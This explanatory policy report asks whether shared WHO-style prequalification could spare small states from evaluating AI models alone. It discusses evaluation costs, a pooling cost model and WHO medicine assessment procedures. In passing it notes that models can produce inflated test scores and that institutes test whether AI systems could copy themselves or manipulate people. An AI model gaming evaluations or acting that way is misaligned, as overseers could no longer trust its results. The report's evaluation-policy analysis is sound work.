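# Could Shared International Prequalification Spare Small States from Evaluating AI Alone?

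## What would a small state need to evaluate an AI model alone?

Most governments that use artificial intelligence get it from abroad. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the largest general-purpose models, and firms elsewhere build products on top of them. A health ministry in a country of two million people might want a chatbot that helps patients judge whether to see a doctor, and a local firm might offer one that runs on an American company's model. Nobody on the ministry's staff has tested such a model, but before signing, the ministry would like to know how often the chatbot misses an emergency, whether it makes up drug doses, and how easily a user can get it to give dangerous advice.

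Many countries cannot assess every medicine they import, so they rely on the World Health Organization (WHO) to assess a medicine once, and then each country makes its own decision. Whether this approach could work for AI models depends partly on what a state would need to test the models itself and how much that would cost.

AI evaluation means testing a model or system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and what risks it poses. For example, a team might give the chatbot five hundred invented patient histories and ask doctors to mark its answers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, such as Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic at first judged too dangerous to release.

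Prequalification is an assessment by a shared body, made before any national decision, that a product meets a stated standard. For example, WHO prequalifies a malaria drug, and a national regulator then decides whether to register it. Reliance means giving weight to another body's assessment while remaining responsible for one's own decision. The ministry relies on a foreign institute if it reads the institute's test results, adds a few checks and signs the contract on its own authority. Recognition means accepting another body's decision as one's own, usually under a rule or treaty. If a treaty made a neighbour's approval of a chatbot valid at home, the ministry would have nothing left to decide. Reliance takes more work than recognition because somebody in the ministry still has to understand the results.

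The ministry could instead rely on the developer's claims about its model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists companies' conflict of interest in assessing their own models among the field's main difficulties. Governments seem to share this concern. Granados Hernández reports for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that they don't want to depend on either companies' claims or classified assessments by the US government.

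### Which states count as small

A country's population is a poor guide to whether it can evaluate AI models. Singapore has about six million people and was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. CEPA lists the other founders as the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, and says that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* adds India. Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, with more than 200 million people each, appear on neither list.

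A "small state" here means a state whose staff, budget or market is too small to sustain its own evaluation of leading AI models. Market size is part of the definition because a developer has much less commercial reason to answer a regulator who controls access to two million customers than one who controls access to a large market.

A state with an institute may still lack the capacity to evaluate AI alone. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for standing evaluation capacity in Africa, which they define as dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. By the capacity definition, Kenya is still a small state for some purposes, though it is far ahead of most of its neighbours.

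### What an evaluation requires

The evaluator first needs access to the model. The most limited kind is through an API, which lets the evaluator send in text and get text back. With deeper access, the evaluator can also examine the model's internal workings. Access may begin before the model is released. Adan and colleagues measure access against AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluation that sets open-ended queries as the minimum and access to internals as the ideal.

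The minimum is probably enough for much of what the ministry needs to know about its chatbot, since anyone who can buy the product can question it. It is less useful for finding out whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities that its ordinary answers don't reveal. None of the twelve African evaluation projects in the study, which date from 2022 to 2025, documents access to an unreleased version or to the internals of a proprietary system. The projects produced their evidence after the companies had decided to release. Evaluators can examine the internals of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but they have to supply the machines to run them.

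The computing power needed to evaluate a model varies enormously with the question. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) for a study of speech recognition. A team in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade GPU to assess an AI system for fetal ultrasound on scans from hospitals in five African countries. Adan and colleagues conclude from the Barcelona case that the African hospitals were left out of the analysis because they lacked the combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, not because of hardware. Hardware is a constraint elsewhere, though. Their paper cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. A frontier model that works for hours as an agent, using tools and writing code, also needs far more computing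 per test than a model that reads one scan.

The state would also need test sets and the tools to run and score them. A test set for the chatbot would consist of the patient histories and an agreed idea of what a good answer looks like, and someone with medical training has to write both. The software is easier to get, because the UK's AI Security Institute gives away its evaluation framework, Inspect, and a small state would not have to write that code again. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect.

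Staff are harder to find. An evaluation team needs people who can run large models, people who can attack them, and specialists in whatever field the tests cover. AI companies want the same people. The UK institute has hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories despite paying less than the private sector. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that its success came from early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. A ministry in a country without a large AI industry would have to recruit from abroad or train people whom a company could then hire away. Volunteers can fill some of the gap. SAfriSenti, a South African project on sentiment in African languages, ran without external funding on university hardware and rented cloud machines, but its dependence on volunteer annotators limited how large it could grow.

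An institute that already has the necessary capacity can evaluate a model quickly. The UK institute published its assessment of Claude Mythos within a week. But building that capacity takes years, and maintaining it takes continuing funding. All twelve African projects ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing, each with its own application. A team in that position can test this year's model well and still lack the resources to test next year's.

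Finally, the evaluator needs legal standing, which includes both protection from retaliation and the power to demand access. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats, and Adan and colleagues cite calls for a safe harbour, a legal guarantee against such retaliation. A government body has less to fear from lawsuits, but it can still lose access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that even the UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill; in autumn 2026 its early access lapsed for 17 days at the request of the White House. A small state could pass a law requiring access, but the company could then decline to sell there, which would probably affect the state's patients more than the company.

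### What it costs

The best public benchmark is the UK's AI Security Institute, which reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October, Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, still put the staff at "over a hundred" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Later that month the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is unclear how many years that money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. The £66 million is about $89 million a year at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to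 guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

This is a high benchmark. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team of its kind. Its work covers cyber attacks, safeguards, and whether AI systems could copy themselves or manipulate people, as well as basic research. A health ministry buying one chatbot needs only a small part of that capacity, but a state that wanted to evaluate every frontier model itself would need much more of it.

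No official cost per model seems to be public, but the institute's budget allows a rough estimate. The institute opened in November 2023. If it had spent £66 million a year until March 2026, the end of the period that DSIT's report covers, it would have spent about £160 million. Divided by 30 models, that is a little over £5 million each, or about $7 million. This estimate could be well off in either direction. It may be too high because much of the budget pays for research and grants unrelated to any particular model, or too low because a separate programme funds the supercomputers. Earlier budgets may also have been different. A few million dollars seems a reasonable order of magnitude for a thorough evaluation of a frontier model by a national institute, though the African projects show that a narrow study can cost a tiny fraction of that.

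A small state that managed to find $5 million for an evaluation would get a useful, informed estimate of how a chatbot will perform, but not certainty. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, to argue that current tests often fail to predict how a system performs in real use. Models can produce inflated scores, and test conditions can differ from those in the clinic or office where people use the product. The state would therefore have to keep monitoring the chatbot after buying it.

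### What pooling would save

Much of an evaluation gives the same result whoever runs it. If a model can help a novice break into a hospital's computers, it can do so in any country, so if thirty states each test for this, they pay for the same result thirty times. A simple cost model shows how much sharing might save.

Let *n* be the number of states and *C* the common cost of evaluating one model, meaning all the tests that every state would otherwise repeat. Let *a* be the local cost to each state of reading the results and checking the product in its own setting. Let *g* be the shared overhead of working together, such as a secretariat and the meetings at which states agree on methods. If every state evaluates alone, the total is

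*n*(*C* + *a*)

and if they pool the common part, it is

*C* + *na* + *g*.

If 30 states each evaluate alone, at a common cost of $5 million and a local cost of $0.2 million, they spend 30 × $5.2 million, or $156 million in total. If they pool the work, they pay the $5 million common cost once, plus $6 million in local costs and $3 million in overhead, or $14 million in total. Each state's share falls from $5.2 million to about $0.47 million. These inputs are illustrative, and only the common cost is even loosely tied to the British figures.

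Pooling saves (*n* − 1)*C* − *g*, the difference between the two totals. The local cost cancels because each state pays it either way. With these inputs, pooling would be worthwhile with only two states, since the one evaluation they avoid costs more than the overhead. But with 30 states and $3 million of overhead, pooling loses money if the common cost falls below about $103,000.

| Illustrative case | All alone | Pooled | Saving |
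|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 30 states, *C* = $5m, *a* = $0.2m, *g* = $3m | $156m | $14m | $142m |
| Only 5 states join | $26m | $9m | $17m |
| Common tests cost $0.5m | $21m | $9.5m | $11.5m |
| Common tests cost $0.05m | $7.5m | $9.05m | −$1.55m |
| Local work costs $2m per state | $210m | $68m | $142m |

In the last row, the saving is the same $142 million as in the base case, but the pooled bill is almost five times as large, and local costs now make up most of it. How much of an evaluation countries can share is an empirical question, and a chatbot that has to work in the country's own languages may need a lot of local testing.

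These costs are also for a single model, and the UK institute has tested roughly a dozen a year. At that pace, under the base case, a state working alone would spend about $62 million a year, not far from what Britain actually spends, and a state in the pool would spend about $5.6 million. Even the pooled cost is a lot for a small ministry, so it would presumably do local checks only on the few models that its own hospitals and offices want to use.

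### Coverage more than savings

The $142 million is misleading in one important respect, because it is based on the assumption that all thirty states would otherwise have paid for their own evaluations. Small states, by the definition above, can't sustain that. Most of them now buy or refuse the chatbot without testing it, and so spend nothing on evaluation.

Suppose instead that only two of the thirty states would have tested the model alone, spending a total of $10.4 million. Pooling costs $14 million, which is $3.6 million more, but it gives 28 more states an evaluation. If three states would have tested alone, pooling saves $1.6 million. If none would have, the whole $14 million is new spending. The evidence suggests that few states would test alone. None of the twelve African projects had the combination of computing power, permanent staff and long mandate that repeated evaluation needs,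 and lists of national institutes include only about fifteen worldwide.

The case for pooling, at least for small states, therefore rests mainly on coverage. Thirty governments would have test results when they decide, at under half a million dollars each, whereas perhaps one or two would have them without pooling. Whether that is a good use of money depends on whether the results change any decisions. The politics are also harder than the $156 million comparison suggests, because a finance minister who currently spends nothing on AI evaluation will see a new cost and no saving. Each state also has some reason to wait, because once others have paid for the common tests, it can use the published results for little more than its local cost.

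Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion without the calculations in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*. They start from the view that international cooperation is costly and that many AI issues don't need it. They then compare nine policy areas on four factors that give states a reason to act together: cross-border externalities (effects that spill from one country into another), regulatory arbitrage (companies moving to wherever the rules are weakest), interoperability (the need for different countries' rules and systems to fit together), and uneven governance capacity (some states can do the work and others can't). The last factor describes the health ministry's situation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from one of the partner organisations, describes the danger as "systemic vulnerabilities",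 which suggests that weak oversight in one country can become a problem for the rest.

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from internationalising five areas: model evaluation, oversight of computing providers, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), incident monitoring and risk management protocols. They find lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. Bias mitigation matters to the ministry because bias is part of the problem when a chatbot serves one ethnic or language group worse than another. A small state may therefore have to work out locally some of what it most needs to know. The finding on evaluation doesn't show that states need a central body to issue approvals, since they can also internationalise evaluation by agreeing on common methods or swapping results.

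Uneven capacity can also be a reason not to share evaluations, depending on who runs the tests. Adan and colleagues argue that access to other people's evaluations can widen participation but make dependence more permanent if the richer partners keep choosing the methods, running the models and deciding what counts as harm. They think more resources on the same terms would not close that gap. They want participants in joint testing to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand of the work. That would give small states more say over the results, but it would also shift spending from common to local costs and move the pooled bill from the table's first row towards its last.

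## How does WHO prequalification turn one assessment into many national decisions?

Countries have pooled the common part of assessing medicines for almost forty years. WHO started prequalification in 1987 to help UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, choose which vaccines to buy. Medicines followed in 2001, starting with antiretroviral drugs for HIV and later including drugs for malaria, tuberculosis, reproductive health and other needs. WHO now also assesses diagnostic tests and other medical devices, syringes, vaccine refrigerators, bed nets, insecticides and snake antivenoms. WHO had listed more than 1,700 products by the end of 2025, according to its *Prequalification of health products* (2026).

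Many medicines regulators are in much the same position as the health ministry with its chatbot. WHO estimates that 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines, but it doesn't regulate on those countries' behalf. A company can't sell a prequalified medicine in Malawi until Malawi's regulator registers it, or permits its sale. Prequalification provides the assessment, and a separate arrangement, the Collaborative Registration Procedure, shares it with the national regulators who have to decide.

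### One tablet's route onto the list

In February 2026 WHO invited manufacturers to submit a new form of rifampicin, one of the main drugs against tuberculosis. The 100 mg tablet disperses in water and has a score line for breaking it in half, which makes small doses easier to give. WHO's tuberculosis programme, which had recently commissioned a review of the evidence on dosing, asked for the addition, according to WHO's *23rd Invitation to Manufacturers of Antituberculosis Medicines* (2026). WHO assesses only the types of product it has invited. It issued this invitation jointly with UNICEF, the Global Drug Facility (which buys tuberculosis medicines) and two other health bodies, so manufacturers can see that likely buyers want the tablet before they spend money on an application.

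Suppose a company in Bangladesh makes a generic, a copy of a drug that someone else developed. It sends WHO a dossier, normally in the common technical document format, which many regulators accept. The dossier covers what goes into the tablet, how the company makes and tests it, how long it keeps, and the information in the patient leaflet. For a generic, the main clinical evidence is usually a bioequivalence study, in which volunteers take the company's tablet and an established version at different times while researchers measure the drug in their blood. If the levels match closely enough, the company can rely on the original drug's record instead of repeating the large trials.

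WHO's assessors review the dossier and send questions, and the company replies with explanations or new data. The assessors' standards are based on practices that leading regulators have agreed on and a WHO expert committee has adopted, according to WHO's *What We Do*. Manufacturers can also consult *The International Pharmacopoeia*, a reference work of drug specifications, and guidance from WHO's prequalification staff. The committee can take a long time to approve a text, as WHO concedes in *Guidance Documents*, even though medicines change slowly compared with AI models.

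Some of the assessors come from the countries that use the results. In 2025, ten members of a pool of African assessors worked on prequalification, according to WHO's annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Adan and colleagues want roughly this kind of participation for African evaluators in AI testing.

The dossier only describes how the factory is supposed to work, so WHO also inspects the plant and, where necessary, the research organisation that ran the bioequivalence study. In 2025 WHO carried out 186 inspections across all product types, of which 135 were on site, 50 were based on documents and one was done remotely in real time. WHO can also have a laboratory test samples, for example to check that each tablet contains the right amount of rifampicin.

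If the tablet passes, WHO adds it to a public list. Through the listing, WHO advises UN agencies only that the tablet, as manufactured at the named sites, is "acceptable, in principle" for them to buy. WHO's *Procedure to enable prequalification of products approved by SRAs* (2025) quotes this wording from the basic rules. If the company starts making the same tablet at another factory, the listing doesn't automatically cover tablets made there. WHO also publishes summaries of the assessment and the inspections, without the confidential parts, and continues to monitor the product.

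### Borrowing another regulator's assessment

WHO has little reason to repeat the full assessment of a medicine that the European Medicines Agency has already approved. Since medicines prequalification began, WHO has had an abridged route for such products, in which the company sends a much shorter set of documents and WHO accepts the other regulator's evaluation. The Global Health Technologies Coalition (GHTC) and the Duke Global Health Innovation Center studied two dozen prequalified products and found that this route cut the average time from 17 months to six, according to GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*.

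The abridged route depends on knowing which regulators to trust. WHO used to decide this largely by membership. It treated a regulator as "stringent" if it belonged to an international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, and from 2017 only if it had belonged before 23 October 2015. A regulator that joined later couldn't qualify, however well it worked. WHO (2021) set out a policy, since revised, to replace this test with an evaluation of what each regulator can do.

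WHO first places the national system on a scale of four maturity levels. At level 1, only some elements of regulation exist, and at level 2, the system partly performs its essential functions. Level 3 means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system, and level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving. Mozambique's regulator has reached level 3, according to WebWire's August 2026 press release *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. WHO estimates that two out of three national regulators were still below that level in 2025.

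A regulator that wants others to rely on it can apply to become a WHO Listed Authority. It needs at least level 3 overall and must meet the level 4 indicators for the functions and products it wants listed. WHO then examines its record to see whether it applies international standards consistently. The regulator may rely on others for some tasks, but it can't earn a listing just by adopting their decisions. The first listing normally lasts five years, and WHO can withdraw it. By the end of 2025, WHO had listed 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia. Other regulators and buyers don't have to follow the list, and they remain responsible for how they use it.

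WHO's *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (June 2025) describes how WHO would use these ratings in its own work. When a listed authority has approved a medicine, WHO reads that authority's unredacted assessment and inspection reports and aims to decide, or to send questions, within 60 days of a complete application. If it sends questions, it takes up to another 30 days after the answers arrive, and cancels the application if it still can't approve the product. Once it has processed five products from the same authority this way, WHO will consider whether it can stop reading the reports. It already accepts approvals from ten regulators with a long record, including the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration, without these reports.

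An approval saves WHO less work if it comes from a regulator at level 3 or 4 that isn't a listed authority. Ghana's and Tanzania's regulators have reached level 3. Under a pilot route, a company with an approval from one of these regulators sends WHO the regulator's reports and its own complete dossier. The regulator must have approved the product after reaching level 3. WHO may then rely on the regulator for all or part of the assessment, such as the section on manufacturing quality. WHO's target is 120 days, plus 60 after the company answers any questions. If WHO decides it must visit the factory, the application leaves the pilot and can continue as a full assessment.

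WHO therefore needs more than a regulator's rating. It wants to learn how the regulator writes its reports, where it is less thorough, and which of its decisions it has taken from others. A shared AI evaluator that wanted to use the British or Kenyan institute's results would probably need to read complete reports for a similar period before it could safely read only the conclusions.

Another serious problem with the older abridged route was that WHO listed products without holding full reports on them. It therefore had nothing to pass on to national regulators, and these products couldn't go through the Collaborative Registration Procedure on the basis of their prequalification. In March 2025 WHO proposed a pilot to fix this (*PQT/MED*, 2025). For products from newly listed authorities, WHO now wants each authority's agreement to share its unredacted reports with other countries. WHO also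 runs a parallel version of the procedure for medicines approved by trusted regulators, and 68 national regulators had joined it by December 2025.

### From the list to a national registration

Suppose the rifampicin tablet has passed through the full assessment and the company now wants to sell it in Malawi. By December 2025, 69 regulators, including Malawi's, had joined the Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines, along with the Caribbean Community, whose fifteen participating members count as one regional body. WHO first piloted the procedure in June 2012. WHO (2016) sets out the rules, and WHO put a revised version out for comment in 2026 (WHO, *Health products policy and standards*).

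Before any application, the regulator signs an agreement with WHO and names up to three people who can see confidential files. Each also signs a separate confidentiality undertaking.

The company must then apply to Malawi's regulator in the normal way, pay the normal fee and state on a form that it wants to use the procedure. It also signs a consent allowing WHO to give Malawi its reports on the tablet. If the company also wants to sell in Zambia, it signs another consent. The regulator can decline to use the procedure for a particular product, perhaps because the medicine doesn't fit national treatment guidelines or because an ordinary review is nearly finished. This is rare, according to WHO's *FAQ* (2018).

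WHO has 30 days from the consent to put its complete assessment and inspection reports, along with any laboratory results, on a secure website. These contain far more than the public summaries. The regulator also gets the company's summary of its quality data with the assessors' notes, WHO's questions, the company's answers, and the faults that inspectors told the factory to correct. The company submits its whole dossier directly to Malawi, so WHO doesn't send it. Malawi's staff can therefore compare the company's claims with the WHO assessors' views of them.

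WHO doesn't share everything with the regulator. If the company buys its rifampicin from a supplier that keeps part of its manufacturing process secret, WHO can share those details only with the supplier's agreement. WHO shares an assessment only after the product has passed and appears on the list, so a regulator can't use the procedure to read about a product that failed. The company can also withdraw at any time, and the regulator must then stop using the confidential information. These conditions make companies more willing to take part, but they give companies a lot of control over what a small regulator can learn.

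The reports would be of little use if Malawi received a different tablet from the one WHO assessed, so the procedure depends on sameness. Sameness is the condition that the product used in a country is the product that was assessed. WHO defines it for a medicine by four things:

- the same technical dossier;
- the same manufacturing chain, processes and controls;
- the same specifications for the active ingredient and the finished product;
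- the same essential product information, such as what the medicine is for, the dose, the warnings, the storage conditions and the shelf life.

The company may change the brand name or translate the leaflet. But because WHO also assessed the packaging, the company may not call the product prequalified in a different pack size unless WHO has accepted the change. Medicines also change after approval, and the company must report changes that need approval to both WHO and the countries where it has registered the product.

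WHO recommends that the regulator focus on confirming that the tablet is the same as the one WHO assessed, and avoid reassessing data that others have examined thoroughly. It also advises against reinspecting the factory or retesting the tablet before registration. The regulator can then concentrate on whatever depends on the country. Malawi, for example, might look closely at the stability data, which show how long the tablet lasts in heat and humidity. A regulator with more staff can instead do its own assessment and compare it with WHO's as training, and one with very few staff can rely on WHO entirely. Because a regulator can choose any of these three approaches, each country sets its own local cost, in terms of the simple cost model for AI.

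The regulator should normally decide within 60 days and has at most 90. The clock starts once the regulator has a valid application and access to WHO's reports, and it pauses while the company prepares answers to the regulator's questions. If the regulator misses the 90-day limit without giving a good reason, WHO can raise the matter with the head of the agency, but the medicine doesn't automatically become legal to sell. If the company causes the delay, the regulator can switch to its ordinary process.

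Malawi can still refuse the tablet or register it on different terms, for example with an extra warning or a shorter shelf life. It must report its decision to WHO within 30 days and explain any departure from WHO's finding. WHO doesn't generally expect such departures. If Malawi approves the tablet with a different shelf life, WHO no longer regards it as the same product and won't keep it on the public list of medicines registered through the procedure. Buyers who rely on that list can then no longer assume that WHO's findings apply to the version sold in Malawi.

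### Why manufacturers apply

Prequalification is voluntary, and a company that applies has to prepare a dossier, pay for studies, open its factory to inspectors and wait for months. Companies do this mainly because large buyers use WHO's list of prequalified products. WHO names the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the vaccine alliance Gavi, UNICEF, the Global Drug Facility and the UN Population Fund among these buyers. Donors spend billions of dollars a year on purchases made this way, nearly half of it on vaccines. Many governments also consult the list when they spend their own money.

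The buyers make small markets worth serving. Suppose the company would earn $50,000 from selling the tablet in Malawi, and prequalification would cost it $1 million (both figures are invented). It wouldn't apply for Malawi alone. But if the listing lets it compete for orders covering forty similar countries, it could earn $2 million. Applying is then worthwhile even though WHO guarantees no orders, and Malawi gets an assessed tablet.

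After prequalification, companies can also use the Collaborative Registration Procedure to send largely the same dossier to many regulators and face fewer repeat inspections. WHO doesn't charge them for this step. The rewards of prequalification have also attracted manufacturers from outside rich countries, and over 40% of prequalified medicines now come from low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO.

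### What an AI scheme would have to copy

WHO prequalification has four parts: a common standard, a full evidence file, a purchasing incentive and a national decision. An AI scheme with only some of these parts would do much less for a small state.

A common standard allows forty countries to use one result. WHO gives this as a reason to keep prequalifying medicines even as it trusts more national regulators, because otherwise a buyer might have to deal with products made to different specifications. Before one test of the health ministry's chatbot could serve several ministries, somebody would have to decide how many emergencies it may miss, and for which patients.

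WHO has begun to do this for one narrow kind of AI, software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in place of a human reader. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* describes the assessment as a pilot within its medical devices programme. A product is eligible only if WHO's tuberculosis department has already endorsed it in a separate policy review. WHO (2024) had a draft technical specification for such software in February 2024, and WHO (2026) announced the wider devices programme in September 2026, more than two and a half years later. That is a long time in AI, and this software has only one job, with answers that doctors can check against laboratory tests. A general-purpose model has many uses, so an AI scheme would first have to choose which of them to write a standard for.

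The full evidence file lets a relying state, one that uses the shared findings in its own decisions, do more than trust a verdict. When WHO listed medicines without holding full reports, buyers could use the listing, but national regulators had no reports to use in the ordinary collaborative procedure. A ministry that received only a pass mark for its chatbot would likewise want to know which questions the evaluators asked, where the chatbot failed, what the developer changed in response and which exact version they tested. Much of this would be commercially sensitive, and some of it could help people misuse the model, so the ministry would probably need something like the secure website and the signed undertakings.

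The purchasing incentive looks like the hardest part to copy. Donors can influence a rifampicin manufacturer because they pay for a large share of what it sells. Frontier model developers earn most of their money from customers who don't need a listing, so they might not change much if thirty small health ministries agreed to buy only listed chatbots. The ministries would have more influence over local firms that build products on top of the models, because a contract with several ministries could be a large order for such a firm. But those firms can't give an evaluator access to the internals of a model they don't own.

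The national decision takes fewer people than the other parts, but it needs an office with the authority to make it. Malawi's regulator can reject a tablet because the law gives it power over what companies may sell. Few countries have an equivalent office that registers AI systems, so the ministry would probably decide on the chatbot by choosing whether to sign the contract. That decision would cover only what the government buys, not a foreign company's chatbot that a citizen asks about chest pain on her own phone.

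## Has shared assessment worked for countries with small medicines regulators?

Most studies of shared medicines assessment measure how long a country takes to register a medicine, and by that measure the Collaborative Registration Procedure looks very successful. *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, which the research group Rethink Priorities prepared in 2022 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, puts the median time to national registration at 90 days with the procedure and about two years without it. If both figures held for the rifampicin tablet in Malawi, children there would get it about 21 months sooner.

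The procedure probably saves less time than the difference between the two figures. A medicine that enters it has already passed WHO's assessment, so its dossier is in good order and an ordinary review might also be quick. The company decides where to use the procedure, and it may prefer countries where it expects a prompt decision. The two figures may also not cover the same days, because the procedure's count leaves out the time the company takes to answer questions.

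The two-year figure may also be out of date. Urli Hodges, Crissman and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Complexity to Improve Global Access*, the full review by GHTC and Duke, found that national approval came about five months after prequalification on average. Compared with five months, 90 days saves roughly two months rather than 21. Two months is probably an underestimate, because the five-month average includes countries that used the procedure. The review also found that approval came faster in participating countries than elsewhere. This comparison is fairer because all the products were prequalified, but countries with well-run regulators may be more likely to join.

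Because countries joined in different years, a more convincing study would compare each country's times for similar medicines before and after joining, and set the change against countries that hadn't joined yet. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* reports that participating countries had completed 403 registrations by about 2018, so there would be plenty of cases to study.

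The parallel route, for medicines that a trusted regulator has already assessed, is smaller. From 2015 to mid-2021, companies made 88 applications for 16 medicines, and regulators in 23 countries granted 59 approvals. Most of the medicines were for HIV, malaria, haemophilia or long-term contraception. The European Medicines Agency's assessments supported 47 of the approvals and the British regulator's supported the other 12.

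WHO evaluated the pilot years, 2015 to 2018, by interviewing and surveying participants. Regulators reported that the route took about 40% less time, on average, than their own fastest procedure. This seems more believable than a fall from two years to 90 days, because it compares the route with the regulators' best performance. But the figure relies on reports from regulators who wanted the scheme to continue, and there was no control group.

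The approvals also average fewer than four countries per medicine. The 29 applications without an approval don't give a refusal rate, since some may still have been under review in 2021. Regulators complained that they received too few applications. Companies said that some regulators missed the deadlines and still repeated factory inspections and laboratory tests. Those regulators had to read the foreign assessment and still do most of the work themselves.

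Faster registration would be a poor result if it let in worse medicines, but the limited evidence on quality is encouraging. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reports that in a 2008 survey, 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Companies with good factories may be more likely to apply, so the survey doesn't show that WHO made the medicines better. It does suggest that buyers could use the listing to identify better medicines, which is what a country relying on it most needs. We can't say the same of an AI approval until someone compares how approved and unapproved chatbots perform in real clinics.

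Rethink Priorities estimates that prequalification costs $30 million to $40 million a year, less than half of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. It cites a 2019 external assessment in which the savings were 30 to 40 times the cost. Those savings came from competition between manufacturers, which lowers prices. An AI scheme might not produce similar savings if all the listed chatbots ran on the same two or three companies' models.

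### Regional pools

WHO's scheme leaves out many medicines, and some countries are too small to do much with the assessments they receive. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Dias and colleagues, 2020) compared 35 countries in the Americas and found that those with smaller populations and smaller total economies tend to have less regulatory capacity, but that capacity does not follow income per person. A rich island can still have a weak regulator because it has few specialists to hire and collects little in fees. In several regions, neighbouring countries have responded by sharing the work.

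The Caribbean Regulatory System, the pool that serves the smallest countries, covers 15 members with a combined population of 17 million. In its first years it had one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers. It considers only medicines that WHO or another reference authority has approved. The staff check that the product is the same as the approved one, review the main documents and recommend it to the members, who are supposed to decide within 60 days.

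In *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines*, Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020) measured how long this took. The system recommended ten medicines in 2017, with a median time of 57.5 days from receiving the dossier to notifying the company. In 2018 it recommended eleven, and the median rose to 148 days. The full-time officer had left in December 2017, and the replacement started the following March. The 2018 applications also included fewer medicines from WHO's list and more that needed extra checking, so the vacancy may not explain the whole delay. Still, when a shared system has a staff of two or three, one resignation can delay assessments by months.

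The reference authorities didn't share their confidential reports on these medicines, so the Caribbean staff had to rely on public sources, which made the extra checking harder. Liberti and colleagues explain that large regulators give low priority to confidentiality agreements with very small ones, which have little to offer in return. A small state seeking full AI test reports through its own bilateral agreements could well be given the same low priority, whereas WHO's standard agreement gives Malawi the same access as a much larger country.

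The study can't show whether Caribbean patients got the medicines sooner, because no data were available on what members did with the recommendations. The 2017 median would still have been 57.5 days if no member had registered anything. Some members may have had no legal way to act on a recommendation, because an earlier regional analysis found that only 55% of non-Latin Caribbean countries legally required companies to register medicines.

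The East African Community's pool does more of the assessment itself. It started with Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and South Sudan joined later. Zanzibar, part of Tanzania, has its own regulator. Two national regulators write the first assessment of each medicine, and then all of them discuss it. Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues (2020), many of whom worked for the programme or its member regulators, report in *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative* that the pool assessed 83 applications from 2015 to August 2019 and recommended 36. After about ten years, the totals were roughly 202 products reviewed and 107 recommended, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*.

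The median time for a joint assessment fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023, according to *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026). That review covered 19 sources and didn't appraise their quality. Most of the improvement seems to have come by 2019, when the median was 240 days according to Mashingia and colleagues. Regulators don't control all of this time. Up to 2019, the median assessment took 372 days, of which companies spent 170 answering questions.

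After a favourable joint finding, a company must still apply and pay a fee in each country before it can sell there, as *Industrial perceptions of medicines regulatory harmonization in the East African Community* explains. The target for this national step was three months. Up to 2019, Tanzania and Zanzibar took 60 to 90 days, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda took 120 to 180, and Burundi took between 334 and 912 days for the only two products it registered. These times include any delay by the company in applying. In a subsequent study, all five authorities far exceeded a later target of 116 days.

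It is therefore hard to separate how often the members followed the joint finding from how often companies asked them to. The first two medicines through the pool were bevacizumab and trastuzumab, cancer drugs that the Swiss company Roche submitted in 2015. US regulators had approved them in 2004 and 1998, but no country in the community had registered either. Tanzania registered both within four months of the joint application. Kenya and Uganda followed, and Roche chose not to register them in the community's other countries. By 2019 only one of the 36 recommended products, another cancer drug, had reached as many as five national regulators.

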